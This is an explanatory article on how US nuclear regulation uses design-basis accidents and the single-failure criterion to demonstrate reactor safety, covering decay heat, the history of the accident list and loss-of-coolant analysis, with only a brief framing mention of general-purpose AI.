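# Design-basis accidents and the single-failure criterion: how reactor safety is demonstrated, and whether the method fits general-purpose AI

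## What must a reactor applicant show before it gets a license?

In US nuclear regulation, a design-basis accident is a postulated accident that a plant must withstand without losing the equipment that protects the public. This definition closely follows the glossary entry *Design-basis accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors. An applicant for a power reactor license must show by calculation that its plant survives each accident on a fixed list. Each calculation must also assume that one further component fails somewhere in the systems meant to cope with the accident. This assumption is the single-failure criterion.

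The method replaces the open question of whether the plant is safe with a finite set of calculations that a regulator can check. Whether a similar method could work for general-purpose AI, which has no fixed set of uses, depends on why this one works for reactors.

### Heat after shutdown

The standard US power reactor is a light-water reactor, cooled by ordinary water. Its fuel is uranium dioxide pellets stacked inside long sealed metal tubes, and a large core holds tens of thousands of these tubes. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the two fragments fly apart and heat the pellet. The split also frees more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away. In a boiling-water reactor, this water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel and drives the turbine. In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water liquid, and it passes its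 heat through the walls of a steam generator to boil water in a second circuit.

Control rods, which absorb neutrons, stop the chain reaction within seconds of dropping into the core, but the core keeps producing heat. The nuclear engineer Touran (2011) explains that the fragments of split nuclei, called fission products, are radioactive and go on producing heat after the chain reaction stops. This decay heat accounts for about 7% of the 200 million electronvolts that an average fission produces, according to the US Department of Energy (DOE) training handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993).

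Consider a core rated at 3,400 megawatts (MW) of heat, typical of a large plant. Touran puts decay heat at 6-7% of full power immediately after shutdown, which here comes to between 204 and 238 MW. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* has it falling to about 2% within the first hour (68 MW) and 1% within the first day (34 MW). Touran's figure for one day is somewhat lower, "below 1%". A rough textbook formula, due to Way and Wigner, shows how these round numbers hang together:

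P(t)/P₀ ≈ 0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor ran beforehand, both in seconds. For a core that ran steadily for a year, the formula gives about 6% after one second, 1% after an hour and a little under 0.5% after a day, which is 15 MW for the example core. The small exponent causes difficulty because the heat falls quickly at first and then hardly at all.

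Fifteen megawatts is still enough to boil away more than 6 kilograms of water every second, or about 24 tonnes an hour. So even after a perfect shutdown, a reactor needs working pumps, or some other way of moving heat, for weeks. If the water runs out, the metal tubes overheat and react with steam, which releases hydrogen, and eventually the fuel melts.

### Barriers and safety functions

Three physical barriers keep the fission products away from the public. The innermost is the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. The second is the pressurized cooling circuit, which consists of the reactor vessel and the pipes, pumps and valves connected to it. The outermost is the containment, a strong building or steel shell that is supposed to stay nearly leak-tight if the other two fail. NRC (2016) traces the idea of counting barriers to a 1957 report by its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission.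 According to that report, even after the destruction of the core the public would face no hazard "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached".

To keep the barriers intact, the plant has to perform three safety functions. Control rods stop the chain reaction. Emergency pumps and heat exchangers remove heat, which is usually the hardest of the three for the reason just given. The containment holds in radioactivity, with the help of valves that close the pipes running through its wall.

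These functions can conflict. *Accidents and Transients* (Lochbaum, 2013), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, uses those valves as an example. If a pipe breaks outside the containment, a valve must be able to close it to keep radioactive material from escaping. But if the valve closes while the pipe is intact, it may cut off cooling water to the core. Adding equipment is therefore not enough to make a plant safe, because each new device can also act at the wrong moment.

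### The legal test

As the standard is usually stated, an applicant must show "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. The two parts of that phrase have different sources. "Adequate protection" comes from section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, now codified in the U.S. Code under *License applications*. That section requires an applicant to supply whatever technical information the Commission considers necessary to find that the plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". An applicant for a power reactor license must do so under oath or affirmation.

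The NRC's own licensing rules, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (Title 10, Part 50 of the Code of Federal Regulations), use "reasonable assurance" as their standard of confidence. Before issuing an operating license, the Commission must find that the final design provides reasonable assurance that operation will not endanger the public. Congress has also combined "reasonable assurance" with "adequate protection", for example in the U.S. Code's *Hearings and judicial review*, which sets out what someone challenging a nearly finished plant must show.

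Neither "reasonable assurance" nor "adequate protection" has a numerical definition. Their plain meaning allows some uncertainty and some risk, but the Commission must judge how much. The lists, limits and analysis rules in the rest of the regulations are largely a way to make that judgment in advance instead of from scratch for every plant.

In a contested licensing hearing, the NRC's *Burden of proof* rule requires the applicant to prove its case unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. Part 50 implies the same even when nobody contests the application, because the Commission may not issue an operating license until it has made a positive finding of safety. If the evidence is too thin to support that finding, the plant may not operate, even if opponents have not proved that it is dangerous.

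An applicant must show more if its reactor differs significantly from the light-water designs licensed before 1997 or uses novel means to perform its safety functions. The Code of Federal Regulations requires it to demonstrate the performance of each safety feature through analysis, testing, experience or a combination of these. It must also show that the features do not interfere unacceptably with one another, and have enough data to judge whether its analytical tools are reliable across normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents. Alternatively, the applicant can build a prototype and test it over the same range of conditions, and the NRC may require additional safeguards during the test period.

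### The safety analysis report

The applicant makes its case in a safety analysis report. Section 50.34 of Part 50 sets the rules for this report, which an applicant on the traditional route writes twice. It submits a preliminary version with the application for a construction permit and a final version with the application for an operating license. The Commission can grant the construction permit with some safety questions still open if the applicant has described a research program to settle them and there is reasonable assurance of settling them before the latest completion date in the application. The permit does not by itself approve the safety of any design feature. Newer routes also require a final report. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report* requires one for a combined construction and operating license,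 and *Contents of applications for operating licenses; technical information* requires one for an operating license under the recent Part 53.

Much of the report describes the site and its weather, the plant and its systems, the quality assurance program, staff training and emergency plans. The argument for safety rests on two other parts.

One requirement is a statement of design bases, which gives the function each important piece of equipment must perform and the values that bound its design. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (Pietrangelo, 1999), from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, works through the auxiliary feedwater system of a pressurized-water reactor, which supplies water to the steam generators when the main supply is lost. The system's function is to remove decay heat, and its bounding values include a minimum flow, the number of seconds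 within which that flow must begin, and the maximum pressure it must overcome.

The other part is the accident analysis, in which the applicant works out how the plant responds to disturbances and accidents and what margin remains. It includes a deliberately pessimistic test of the site. The applicant assumes that fission products have escaped from the core into the containment, then uses the containment's expected leak rate and the local weather to calculate doses outside. A person at the edge of the exclusion area, the land the operator controls, must receive no more than 25 rem (0.25 sievert) in any two-hour period. The same limit applies at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone for the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass.

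The safety analysis also binds the operator after the NRC issues the license. The NRC derives each plant's technical specifications, the operating limits written into its license, from the safety analysis report. If an accident calculation relies on a temperature or pressure being below a given value, that value becomes an operating limit. An operator who cannot meet it must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy already written into the specifications. Without these limits, a plant might over several decades come to differ from the one analyzed before construction.

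NRC staff review the report using a manual, the Standard Review Plan. An applicant need not follow the plan, but an applicant for a light-water plant must identify every difference between its design and the plan's criteria and explain why its alternative satisfies the regulations. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a separate panel, also reviews each power reactor application, and under the U.S. Code its report goes into the public record unless classification prevents it. The Commission then makes the legal finding.

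A rule the NRC proposed in 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would remove wording from section 50.34 that the agency considers too prescriptive. The preliminary report would then need only enough detail for the NRC to make its required findings.

### One power failure, several categories

Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant's connection to the electrical grid. This is an anticipated operational occurrence, a disturbance that engineers expect at least once in a plant's life. Lochbaum cites NRC figures for 2012 of 0.422 such disturbances per pressurized-water reactor and 0.554 per boiling-water reactor, or roughly one every two years at each plant.

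The reactor shuts down and emergency diesel generators start, powering the pumps that remove decay heat. The generators are safety-related equipment, the legal class that must work during and after design-basis events. Equipment belongs to this class if it is relied on to keep the cooling circuit intact, to shut the reactor down and hold it there, or to prevent or limit accidents that could expose people off the site to doses comparable to the regulatory limits. Section 50.2 uses the phrase "design basis events" in its definition of "safety-related" but does not define the phrase. The 2026 proposal would add a definition there, along with one for "beyond design basis event".

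Safety-related systems normally consist of trains, which are redundant, separated sets of equipment that can each do the job. In Pietrangelo's example, the auxiliary feedwater system has two independent trains containing three pumps, two driven by electric motors and one by a steam turbine. The turbine-driven pump is included partly because it can run without alternating current.

If the diesel generators fail as well as the grid, the plant is in a station blackout. This is a beyond-design-basis event, meaning it is rarer or more severe than the events the safety-related equipment was designed for. The NRC still regulates blackouts, but under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, the analysis does not have to assume a further single failure or a design-basis accident at the same time. Unlike the loss of a grid connection, a design-basis accident is not expected during the plant's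 life. Lochbaum's examples include a break in the largest pipe attached to the reactor vessel, and the applicant's analysis of that break must assume a single failure as well.

These categories are based on defense in depth, which the NRC's *Defense in depth* describes as multiple independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on a single layer, however strong. After a large pipe break, emergency pumps should keep the fuel from melting. If they fail, the containment should hold the radioactive material that escapes, and if the containment leaks, there is an evacuation plan. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), a study published by the NRC, found that people had not always used or defined the term consistently. Although an applicant cannot calculate whether a plant has enough defense in depth, it can calculate whether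 the plant would survive a particular accident.

### What makes the proof finite

The applicant could never finish even that calculation without limits on what it has to consider. A system of only 100 pumps, valves and breakers, each either working or failed, has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30, even ignoring valves that stick halfway and pumps that fail an hour late. A real plant has many thousands of components, and any combination of their states could in principle coincide with any initial fault.

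The applicant analyzes only a listed set of accidents, and in each it assumes one additional failure in the equipment that responds. If the list has 40 accidents and 100 components might fail, these two rules leave 4,000 cases instead of 10^30. Engineers can reduce the number further by analyzing only the most damaging failure for each accident. The training text *Reactor Operation* describes the simplest example of the single-failure assumption, the stuck-rod criterion, which requires that the control rods be able to shut down the reactor even if any one of them fails.

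People chose which accidents to list, and they chose to assume one extra failure when they could have assumed two. An applicant that completes every calculation has shown that its plant survives those accidents under that assumption. Whether that amounts to "adequate protection" depends on how good those choices were. Two years after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, Lochbaum pointed out that a design can meet all its criteria and still fail when the real event is worse than the assumed one.

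## How was the list of accidents drawn up?

The list began as a single accident. In March 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, told Congress that to protect the public, designers had to recognize every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, make such accidents acceptably improbable, and rely on containment and distance if one happened anyway. Nobody could recognize literally every such accident. In the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), Nourbakhsh explains that nobody could estimate the probabilities and consequences of accidents either, because power reactors had too short an operating history and safety analysis was too undeveloped. Engineers instead made conservative assumptions about a hypothetical accident, so that its consequences would set an upper bound on those of real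 ones.

### The maximum credible accident

DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962) describe the procedure in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, usually known by its document number, TID-14844. Engineers first worked through the foreseeable types of accident at a given plant. They then postulated one "maximum credible accident", whose potential hazard no other credible accident would exceed during the plant's life.

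The accident chosen for water-cooled reactors was usually the same. A major pipe breaks completely, the coolant flashes to steam and escapes, the fuel melts, and part of the fission products reaches the air inside the containment. A large release could begin either with a runaway chain reaction that burst the piping or with a pipe that broke by itself. A runaway could burst the piping only if the control rods and relief valves both failed and the pressure then exceeded what the pipes could bear. A spontaneous break required none of this, although DiNunno and colleagues considered the complete shearing of a pipe extremely unlikely. After the break, the fuel would melt only if the emergency water supply also failed or fell short.

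Regulators used this accident to decide how far a reactor had to be from people. In its *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), which became Part 100 of the federal regulations, the Atomic Energy Commission told applicants to assume a release from the core at least as hazardous as that from "any accident considered credible". Applicants used this release to calculate the sizes of the exclusion area and the low-population zone. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people also had to be at least one and one-third times as far from the reactor as the outer edge of the low-population zone.

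DiNunno and colleagues supplied a worked example. All of the core's noble gases enter the containment, along with half of its halogens (the chemical family that includes iodine) and 1% of its solids. Half of the iodine then sticks to surfaces inside the building. The containment leaks 0.1% of its airborne contents per day. Ignoring radioactive decay, the share of the core's iodine that gets out on the first day is

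0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.00025,

or one part in 4,000. In the two hours used to size the exclusion area, it is one part in 48,000. The fuel has melted, yet the public receives almost none of the iodine, because the calculation assumes that the building stays intact. With a leak rate of 10% per day, the early doses would be about 100 times higher.

Larger reactors had to be farther from people. The Atomic Energy Commission's draft *Calculation of Bench Mark Areas and Distances* gave an evacuation distance of 2.2 miles and a distance to the nearest city of 2.9 miles for a reactor producing 100 MW of heat. For a 1,500 MW reactor, the distances were 13.3 and 17.7 miles.

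The AEC had put an example calculation in its proposed rule of February 1961. Many commenters objected that fixed numbers made the rule inflexible and gave too much weight to isolation over engineered safeguards, so the AEC moved the example out of the rule and into TID-14844. In it, DiNunno and colleagues wrote that the assumptions involved a substantial degree of judgment and that the results were approximations, "sometimes relatively poor ones", though they believed the errors tended to make the calculated distances too large.

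One set of comments on the draft went further and questioned whether anyone could identify a maximum believable accident as precisely as the rule seemed to expect. It suggested that each applicant instead identify the types of credible accident for its reactor. Regulators eventually did something closer to this.

Even in 1962, "maximum credible" did not mean the worst accident that could physically happen. The final rule stated that accidents worse than the usual upper limit were conceivable, although highly improbable, and this was one reason for the separate distance to towns.

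### Why containment was no longer enough

A single accident was enough as long as the containment building could be trusted to survive a melted core, because it then hardly mattered what had caused the melting. In "Dilemma over Disasters" and the chapters that follow it in *Containing the Atom*, the NRC historian J. Samuel Walker describes how that confidence weakened.

In 1964 Brookhaven National Laboratory began to update a 1957 study of the worst consequences a reactor accident could have. The laboratory assumed a plant generating 1,000 MW of electricity, a melted core, failed safeguards and a large hole in the containment. Such an accident could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania. The AEC hoped that a low probability would offset these results, and it commissioned an estimate of the probability from the Planning Research Corporation. From 1,500 reactor-years of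 operation, the company concluded with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor-year.

That bound is about the best the data could support. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n reactor-years is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is one in 500 for 1,500 reactor-years. Experts judged the probability to be perhaps as low as one in a billion, two million times smaller. The gap was too wide for the AEC to use measured frequencies to decide which accidents belonged on a list. It never published the Brookhaven update and sent Congress a two-page letter instead.

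The first specific challenge to containment concerned the reactor vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core. Experts had thought a gross failure of the vessel was not credible, so designers provided no safeguards against it. In 1965 Commonwealth Edison applied to build a second reactor at its Dresden site in Illinois, larger than any plant yet licensed. When members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked what would happen if the vessel ruptured, a representative of General Electric, the builder, said the containment could withstand a partial break but not a complete one.

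The committee approved the plant, but in November 1965 it wrote to the AEC asking for better vessel inspection and for designs that could cope with a rupture. Industry reacted angrily. A spokesman for one vessel manufacturer said the possibility of massive failure had been "reduced to zero", and another industry representative complained that his side always had to prove things while the committee could "just think, opine".

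The AEC responded with tougher criteria for making and inspecting vessels. By July 1968 the committee was satisfied with the progress on quality but found less progress on designs that could survive a rupture. The vessel stayed off the list because engineers had made its failure less likely, although they had not shown that a plant could withstand it.

A melted core was harder to set aside, since the maximum credible accident already included one. Larger cores produced more decay heat, and vendors had not enlarged the containments in proportion. Molten fuel might set off a steam explosion, or it might melt through the vessel and then the concrete under the building, a sequence that became known as the "China syndrome". As late as November 1965, minutes of an Advisory Committee meeting treated core melting and containment failure as independent events. By June 1966 a subcommittee was discussing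 what a large mass of molten fuel would do to the containment.

The issue held up two applications that summer, one for a third Dresden reactor identical to the second and one for a second reactor at Indian Point, New York. Neither builder could show how to stop a melted core. General Electric added another system for flooding the core at Dresden. Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" beneath the vessel at Indian Point, but did not treat it as a proven safeguard and relied mainly on two independent core-flooding systems to prevent a melt.

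The AEC then set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Walker notes that its October 1967 report was the first official public statement that containment could be breached after a loss-of-coolant accident. If the largest coolant pipe broke and emergency cooling failed, the molten core seemed likely to penetrate the containment within a few hours to a few days. The task force still judged existing emergency cooling adequate to prevent a melt, but the AEC's regulatory staff thought the test data too limited to justify such confidence.

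After this, an applicant had to show that the core would stay cool, and could no longer assume a meltdown and rely on the containment building alone. Whether the core stays cool depends on how the accident starts. A broken pipe, a seized pump and a control rod thrown out of the core threaten the fuel in different ways and require different safety equipment. This is probably the main technical reason why applicants came to analyse many accidents instead of one, although no single decision marks the change. Walker describes the shift from limiting the effects of accidents to preventing them as gradual, without a formal change of policy.

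The old accident survives in the pessimistic test of the site that applicants still perform.

### Seven ways to upset a reactor

By 1975 the NRC's reviewers had a much longer list. The index to the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* shows that the agency first issued most sections of Chapter 15, on accidents, in November of that year. The *Standard Review Plan* (2007) sorts the events into seven types by their effect on the plant. The examples below mostly concern pressurized-water reactors.

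| Effect on the plant | Example | Why it is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Too much heat removal | A main steam pipe breaks | Colder water returns to the core and can speed up the chain reaction |
| Too little heat removal | The turbine trips | Heat builds up and pressure in the cooling circuit rises |
| Too little coolant flow | A coolant pump seizes | Water passes the fuel too slowly to carry its heat away |
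| Reactivity fault | Pressure ejects a control rod from the core | Power surges within seconds |
| Too much coolant | Emergency cooling starts by mistake | Extra water can overfill the circuit |
| Too little coolant | A pipe in the cooling circuit breaks | The fuel may be left without water |
| Release from another system | A waste-gas system leaks | Radioactive gas escapes without any damage to the core |

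These types describe symptoms, so they are less likely to leave gaps than a list of causes. A pump can lose power, break its shaft or seize, but in each case less water flows past the fuel. An engineer who overlooks one cause of low flow may still have analyzed a case that covers it.

### Sorting by frequency

The second sorting is by how often engineers expect an event. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which describes a pressurized-water reactor designed by Westinghouse, follows an industry standard with four "Conditions":

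- Condition I is normal operation, including startup, shutdown and routine changes in power.
- Condition II covers faults of moderate frequency. At worst they shut the reactor down, and it can then return to operation. The document lists 21, including a turbine trip.
- Condition III covers infrequent faults, which may damage a small fraction of the fuel rods. There are 10, including a small break in the cooling circuit.
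- Condition IV covers limiting faults. Nobody expects them to happen, but the designer postulates them because they could release significant amounts of radioactive material. There are eight, including a large break in the cooling circuit.

Similar faults can fall under different Conditions depending on their severity. In the AP1000, a partial loss of pumped coolant flow is a Condition II event, a complete loss is Condition III, and the sudden seizure of a pump shaft is Condition IV.

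The more often an event is likely to happen, the less harm it is allowed to do. The NRC describes this as keeping risk roughly equal across events, where risk is frequency multiplied by consequence. If one event happens once a year and another once in 10,000 years, the rarer one could do 10,000 times as much harm for the same risk. The review plan groups events into classes described in words, such as events expected several times in a plant's life, and sets stricter limits for the more frequent classes, without calculating the risk of each event. For new plants, it also merges Conditions II and III into anticipated operational occurrences and calls Condition IV events postulated accidents.

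Sorting accidents by frequency works only if a frequent, mild event cannot cause a rare, severe one. If a turbine trip happened every year and by itself broke a large coolant pipe, the pipe break would also be a yearly event, whatever its category. The AP1000 document therefore requires that no Condition II fault lead to a Condition III or IV event, and that no Condition III fault by itself cause a Condition IV event.

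### From many events to a few calculations

An applicant starts by collecting initiating events, the failures or disturbances that start accidents. In its 2007 plan, the NRC asked reviewers to check that the collection was broad enough. A draft revision, the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2023), is stricter and requires the applicant to search systematically for initiating events arising from its own design and site. The familiar lists serve only as examples from earlier reviews.

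The applicant next gives each event a frequency class, which determines the limits it must meet, and groups it with others that affect the plant in the same way. The NRC's index, for example, lists five events under one heading: loss of electrical load, turbine trip, loss of vacuum in the condenser, closure of the main steam valves and a steam pressure regulator that fails closed. All five reduce the reactor's ability to get rid of heat. Within each group, the applicant looks for a bounding case, an event at least as severe as all the others. If it can show that there is one, it can calculate that event in detail and give a reasoned comparison for the rest.

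Such a comparison is easy when engineers know which direction of change makes an event worse. The 2023 draft gives the example of two events that differ only in how fast a valve closes. The faster closure may produce the higher peak pressure, so it bounds the slower one. Comparisons between different types of events need closer scrutiny because several physical effects may interact.

Even a single event may need more than one bounding case. A turbine trip can threaten the cooling circuit by raising its pressure, and the fuel by bringing the cladding closer to overheating. The starting conditions that produce the highest pressure may not be the ones that bring the cladding closest to overheating, so the reviewer checks a separate worst case for each limit. For pipe breaks, the plan calls for analysis of a range of sizes, up to a complete break of the largest pipe.

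The bounding case need not be realistic, and the *AP1000 Design Control Document* acknowledges that some of its conservative combinations of inputs may not be. For instance, an analyst may combine values from different stages in the life of the core to cover all of them with one calculation. The result is useful as an upper bound but does not reliably predict what operators would see on their instruments.

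Grouping also doesn't help if the search missed a whole type of event, and the search depends on knowing what is in the plant. In October 1966, for example, two of the 103 fuel assemblies partly melted in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a small experimental design cooled by liquid sodium, after pieces of zirconium broke loose and blocked the coolant. The zirconium was a safety feature, meant to spread out molten fuel if the core melted. According to Walker, critics faulted the company for leaving the zirconium sheets off its construction drawings. Someone looking for initiating events in those drawings could not have found this one.

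### Who decides what is credible?

The 1962 rule referred to accidents "considered credible" but did not specify who made that judgment or below what probability an accident was not credible. In practice, everyone involved in a license review had a say, and the disputes of 1965 to 1967 show how differently they could judge the same accident.

The Advisory Committee and the regulatory staff disagreed partly because they had different roles. The committee had no formal power to license plants, and one of its duties was to ask awkward hypothetical questions. The staff had to rule on applications within a reasonable time, and they worked for an agency that was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. When the committee drafted a letter about core melting in 1966, the commissioners asked it to hold the letter back, partly because they feared that the public would misunderstand it. Of the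 11 other members of Ergen's task force, six came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutions. Ergen warned that this membership might make the report too optimistic.

The people who made these judgments had test results, operating records and long experience with pressure vessels outside the nuclear industry, so the judgments were not arbitrary. Their disagreements also led to better vessels and emergency cooling. But in those years experts decided which accidents were "incredible" under commercial and political pressure, and without an agreed numerical threshold. The 2023 draft describes the boundary in similar terms. Some conditions, such as several independent failures at once, stayed outside the design basis because people judged them too unlikely. Operating experience later led the NRC to require applicants to address a few of them.

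### Earthquakes and storms

Natural hazards enter the design differently because they have no obvious largest case, whereas the size of a pipe limits how large a break in it can be. For an earthquake or a tornado, the designer needs a design value, such as a strength of ground shaking or a wind speed, that the safety-related equipment must withstand.

The Atomic Energy Commission started with simple rules. In 1962 it said that a plant should meet the building standards used in areas with a similar earthquake history and stand at least a quarter of a mile from the surface location of any known active fault. An unfavorable site could still be acceptable if the design compensated with adequate engineering safeguards.

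Deciding whether such safeguards were adequate required judgment. In 1964, the AEC's staff opposed a reactor proposed for Bodega Bay, California, largely because nobody could test its design for preventing earthquake damage. The Advisory Committee disagreed, arguing that engineers could not test every new feature and had to rely on the laws of physics and properly verified engineering principles.

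NRC guidance for tornadoes and earthquakes later came to use frequencies. Analysts estimate how often a site will experience each wind speed or level of shaking, and the designer chooses a value that should be exceeded only very rarely. The remaining risk can then be calculated. If the yearly chance of exceeding the design value is p, the chance of exceeding it at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. With an illustrative p of one in 10,000, a plant that runs for 60 years has a 0.6% chance of experiencing an event beyond its design value. For 50 such plants at independent sites, the chance that at least one experiences such an event is about 26%. The plant may well survive, since equipment usually has some strength in reserve, but its design-basis calculations no longer guarantee that it will.

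## How is an accident on the list analyzed, and what counts as passing?

For each accident on the list, the applicant simulates the plant's response on a computer and compares the results with fixed limits called acceptance criteria. The classic example is the large-break loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), in which one of the main pipes of the cooling circuit breaks open. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, which the French reactor builder AREVA submitted to the NRC, describes a simulation of this accident almost second by second for a pressurized-water reactor producing 4,590 MW of heat. No utility has built the design in the United States.

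### From the break to a flooded core

The reactor has four cooling loops. In each loop, a pump returns water from the steam generator to the reactor vessel through a pipe called the cold leg. AREVA assumes the break is in a cold leg between the pump and the vessel, where it does the most damage. Emergency water enters the circuit near the break, so any water pumped into the broken leg spills out. The *Calvert Cliffs UFSAR*, the safety report of an operating plant in Maryland, identifies the worst break as being in the same place.

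AREVA varies the size of the break from a tenth of the pipe's cross-section to twice the cross-section, which represents a pipe cut completely through, with water pouring from both ends. EDF Energy's safety case for the British version of the reactor doesn't treat so large a break as an ordinary design-basis accident. *Analyses of the PCC-4 events* stops at a break of the surge line, a smaller pipe, and *Specific Studies* covers a fully severed main pipe separately.

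The times below are for the hottest of AREVA's runs with the plant's first load of fuel.

| Time after the break | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The cold leg breaks and the coolant pumps lose power |
| 8–14 s | Pressurized tanks start injecting water |
| 10 s | Low pressure triggers the start signal for the emergency pumps |
| 28 s | Water reaches the bottom of the fuel |
| 46–50 s | The tanks run empty |
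| 50 s | The emergency pumps begin to deliver water |
| 134 s | The hottest cladding peaks at 1,695°F (924°C) |
| 688 s | The calculation ends |

When the pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and much of the water flashes to steam, a phase called blowdown. Water normally flows to the bottom of the core through the downcomer, a ring-shaped gap inside the vessel wall. During blowdown, the flow in the downcomer reverses and the flow through the core almost stops. Steam removes heat far less well than liquid water, so the cladding starts to heat up. AREVA assumes that the control rods never drop, but the chain reaction stops anyway because it needs water to slow the neutrons down.

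Blowdown ends when the pressurized tanks, called accumulators, begin to inject. They need no electricity because they empty into the cold legs once the pressure in the circuit falls below their own. Their water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and keeps the chain reaction from restarting. During the refill phase, some of this water flows around the downcomer and out of the break, while the rest fills the bottom of the vessel. Until the water reaches the fuel, the hottest rods lose heat mainly by radiating it to cooler rods and the surrounding metal.

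In the reflood phase, water rises around the fuel and boils. The steam carries droplets into the steam generators, where they boil too, and the extra steam holds back the rising water. This is why the cladding keeps getting hotter for more than 100 seconds after water first touches the fuel. By the Way-Wigner formula, a core of this size still produces roughly 100 MW of decay heat when the temperature peaks.

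With a later load of fuel, AREVA's hottest run peaks at 1,625°F after 8.5 seconds. A peak this early comes mostly from heat that the pellets already held when the pipe broke, whereas a late peak depends more on decay heat. A design change that lowers one peak may therefore not lower the other.

AREVA assumes that only two of the plant's four trains of emergency pumps start. A third is out of service for maintenance, and the fourth fails, which is the single failure the rules require AREVA to assume. One of the two working trains pumps into the broken leg, so only the other delivers its full flow to intact pipes, although a cross-connection lets part of the first train's low-pressure flow reach them too. AREVA assumes that all four accumulators work.

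Other designs go through the same phases with different equipment. The AP1000 relies on accumulators and gravity-fed tanks instead of emergency pumps. In the *AP1000 Design Control Document*'s limiting case, the accumulators start after 18 seconds and water begins to reflood the core after about 54 seconds.

Long-term cooling then brings different problems. Water boiling away in the core leaves boric acid behind, which could crystallize and block the flow if enough builds up. At the U.S. EPR, an operator prevents this by redirecting about three-quarters of the low-pressure flow to the other side of the core. AREVA calculates that this works if the operator does it within 6,200 seconds (about 1 hour 43 minutes). The escaping jet can also tear insulation off nearby pipes, and the debris could clog the strainers through which the pumps draw water back from the containment. AREVA's design uses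 metal insulation, which sheds no fibers, and several stages of filters.

### What the limits protect

Section 50.46 of the NRC's licensing rules, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, sets five criteria for a LOCA. The last column gives AREVA's results for the large break.

| Criterion | Limit | What it protects against | U.S. EPR result |
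|---|---|---|---|
| Peak cladding temperature | 2,200°F (1,204°C) | A runaway reaction between cladding and steam, and brittle cladding | 1,695°F |
| Oxidation at any point | 17% of the cladding's thickness | Rods shattering when water cools them suddenly | 1.53% |
| Hydrogen produced | 1% of what all the cladding around the fuel could produce | A hydrogen explosion in the containment | About 0.02% |
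| Core geometry | Must remain coolable | Blocked channels between the rods | At most 75% blocked |
| Long-term cooling | Low temperature for as long as decay heat requires | The core overheating again later | Boron at less than a tenth of the concentration that forms crystals |

The temperature and oxidation limits together keep the cladding from becoming too brittle. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, and the reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up. The reaction also makes the cladding brittle. If brittle rods broke when the water returned, fuel pellets could fall into a heap that water could not easily cool. Westinghouse explains in the *AP1000 Design Control Document* that applicants have traditionally met the fourth criterion by meeting the first two and by checking separately that an earthquake during the accident would not crush the fuel assemblies.

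A plant can pass with damaged fuel. In AREVA's hottest runs, some rods get hot enough to swell and burst. AREVA calculates that swollen rods would block at most 75% of the flow area in the hottest assembly, then assumes the same blockage across the whole core. The plant still passes because the core stays coolable with up to 90% of that area blocked. According to AREVA, severe damage would require a significant amount of cladding to become much hotter than 2,200°F, so exceeding that temperature would not necessarily mean a meltdown.

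A separate calculation gives the radiation doses. It still assumes that the core melts, as in the old maximum credible accident, even though the cooling analysis is supposed to rule that out. For the AP1000, Westinghouse assumes that fission products begin leaking from damaged rods ten minutes after the break. Half an hour later the core starts to melt, and over the next 1.3 hours it releases a further 95% of its noble gases and 35% of its iodine into the containment. Westinghouse calls the assumed melt a major conservatism because it expects no major core damage in a real LOCA.

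The dose at the edge of the exclusion area must stay within 25 rem over the worst two hours, which at the AP1000 run from 1.4 to 3.4 hours after the break. At the low-population zone, Westinghouse adds up the dose over 30 days. Operators in the control room have a stricter limit of 5 rem because they must be able to stay and run the plant. The AP1000 has a 72-hour supply of bottled air to keep contaminated air out of the room.

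### A calculation nobody had tested

The five criteria grew out of a long public dispute over whether the calculations were reliable. The Ergen report had left applicants relying on emergency cooling, which no one had tried on a working reactor. When engineers in Idaho tested a small, electrically heated model in late 1970 and early 1971, almost all of the emergency water flowed around the core and out of the break. The Atomic Energy Commission replied that the model differed too much from a real reactor to settle the matter, and in June 1971 it issued interim criteria with a temperature limit of 2,300°F.

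The Union of Concerned Scientists and a coalition of environmental groups challenged these criteria, and the Commission agreed to hold hearings, which ran from January 1972 into the summer of 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The critics argued that the computer models combined results from small experiments on separate parts of the accident, and that no experiment had tested whether the parts fitted together. They also pointed to poor data on how much water would bypass the core and how far swollen rods would block the flow. Engineers from the Commission's own laboratories in Idaho and at Oak Ridge testified that they had similar doubts. The reactor manufacturers answered that pessimistic assumptions in the models more than made up for the gaps.

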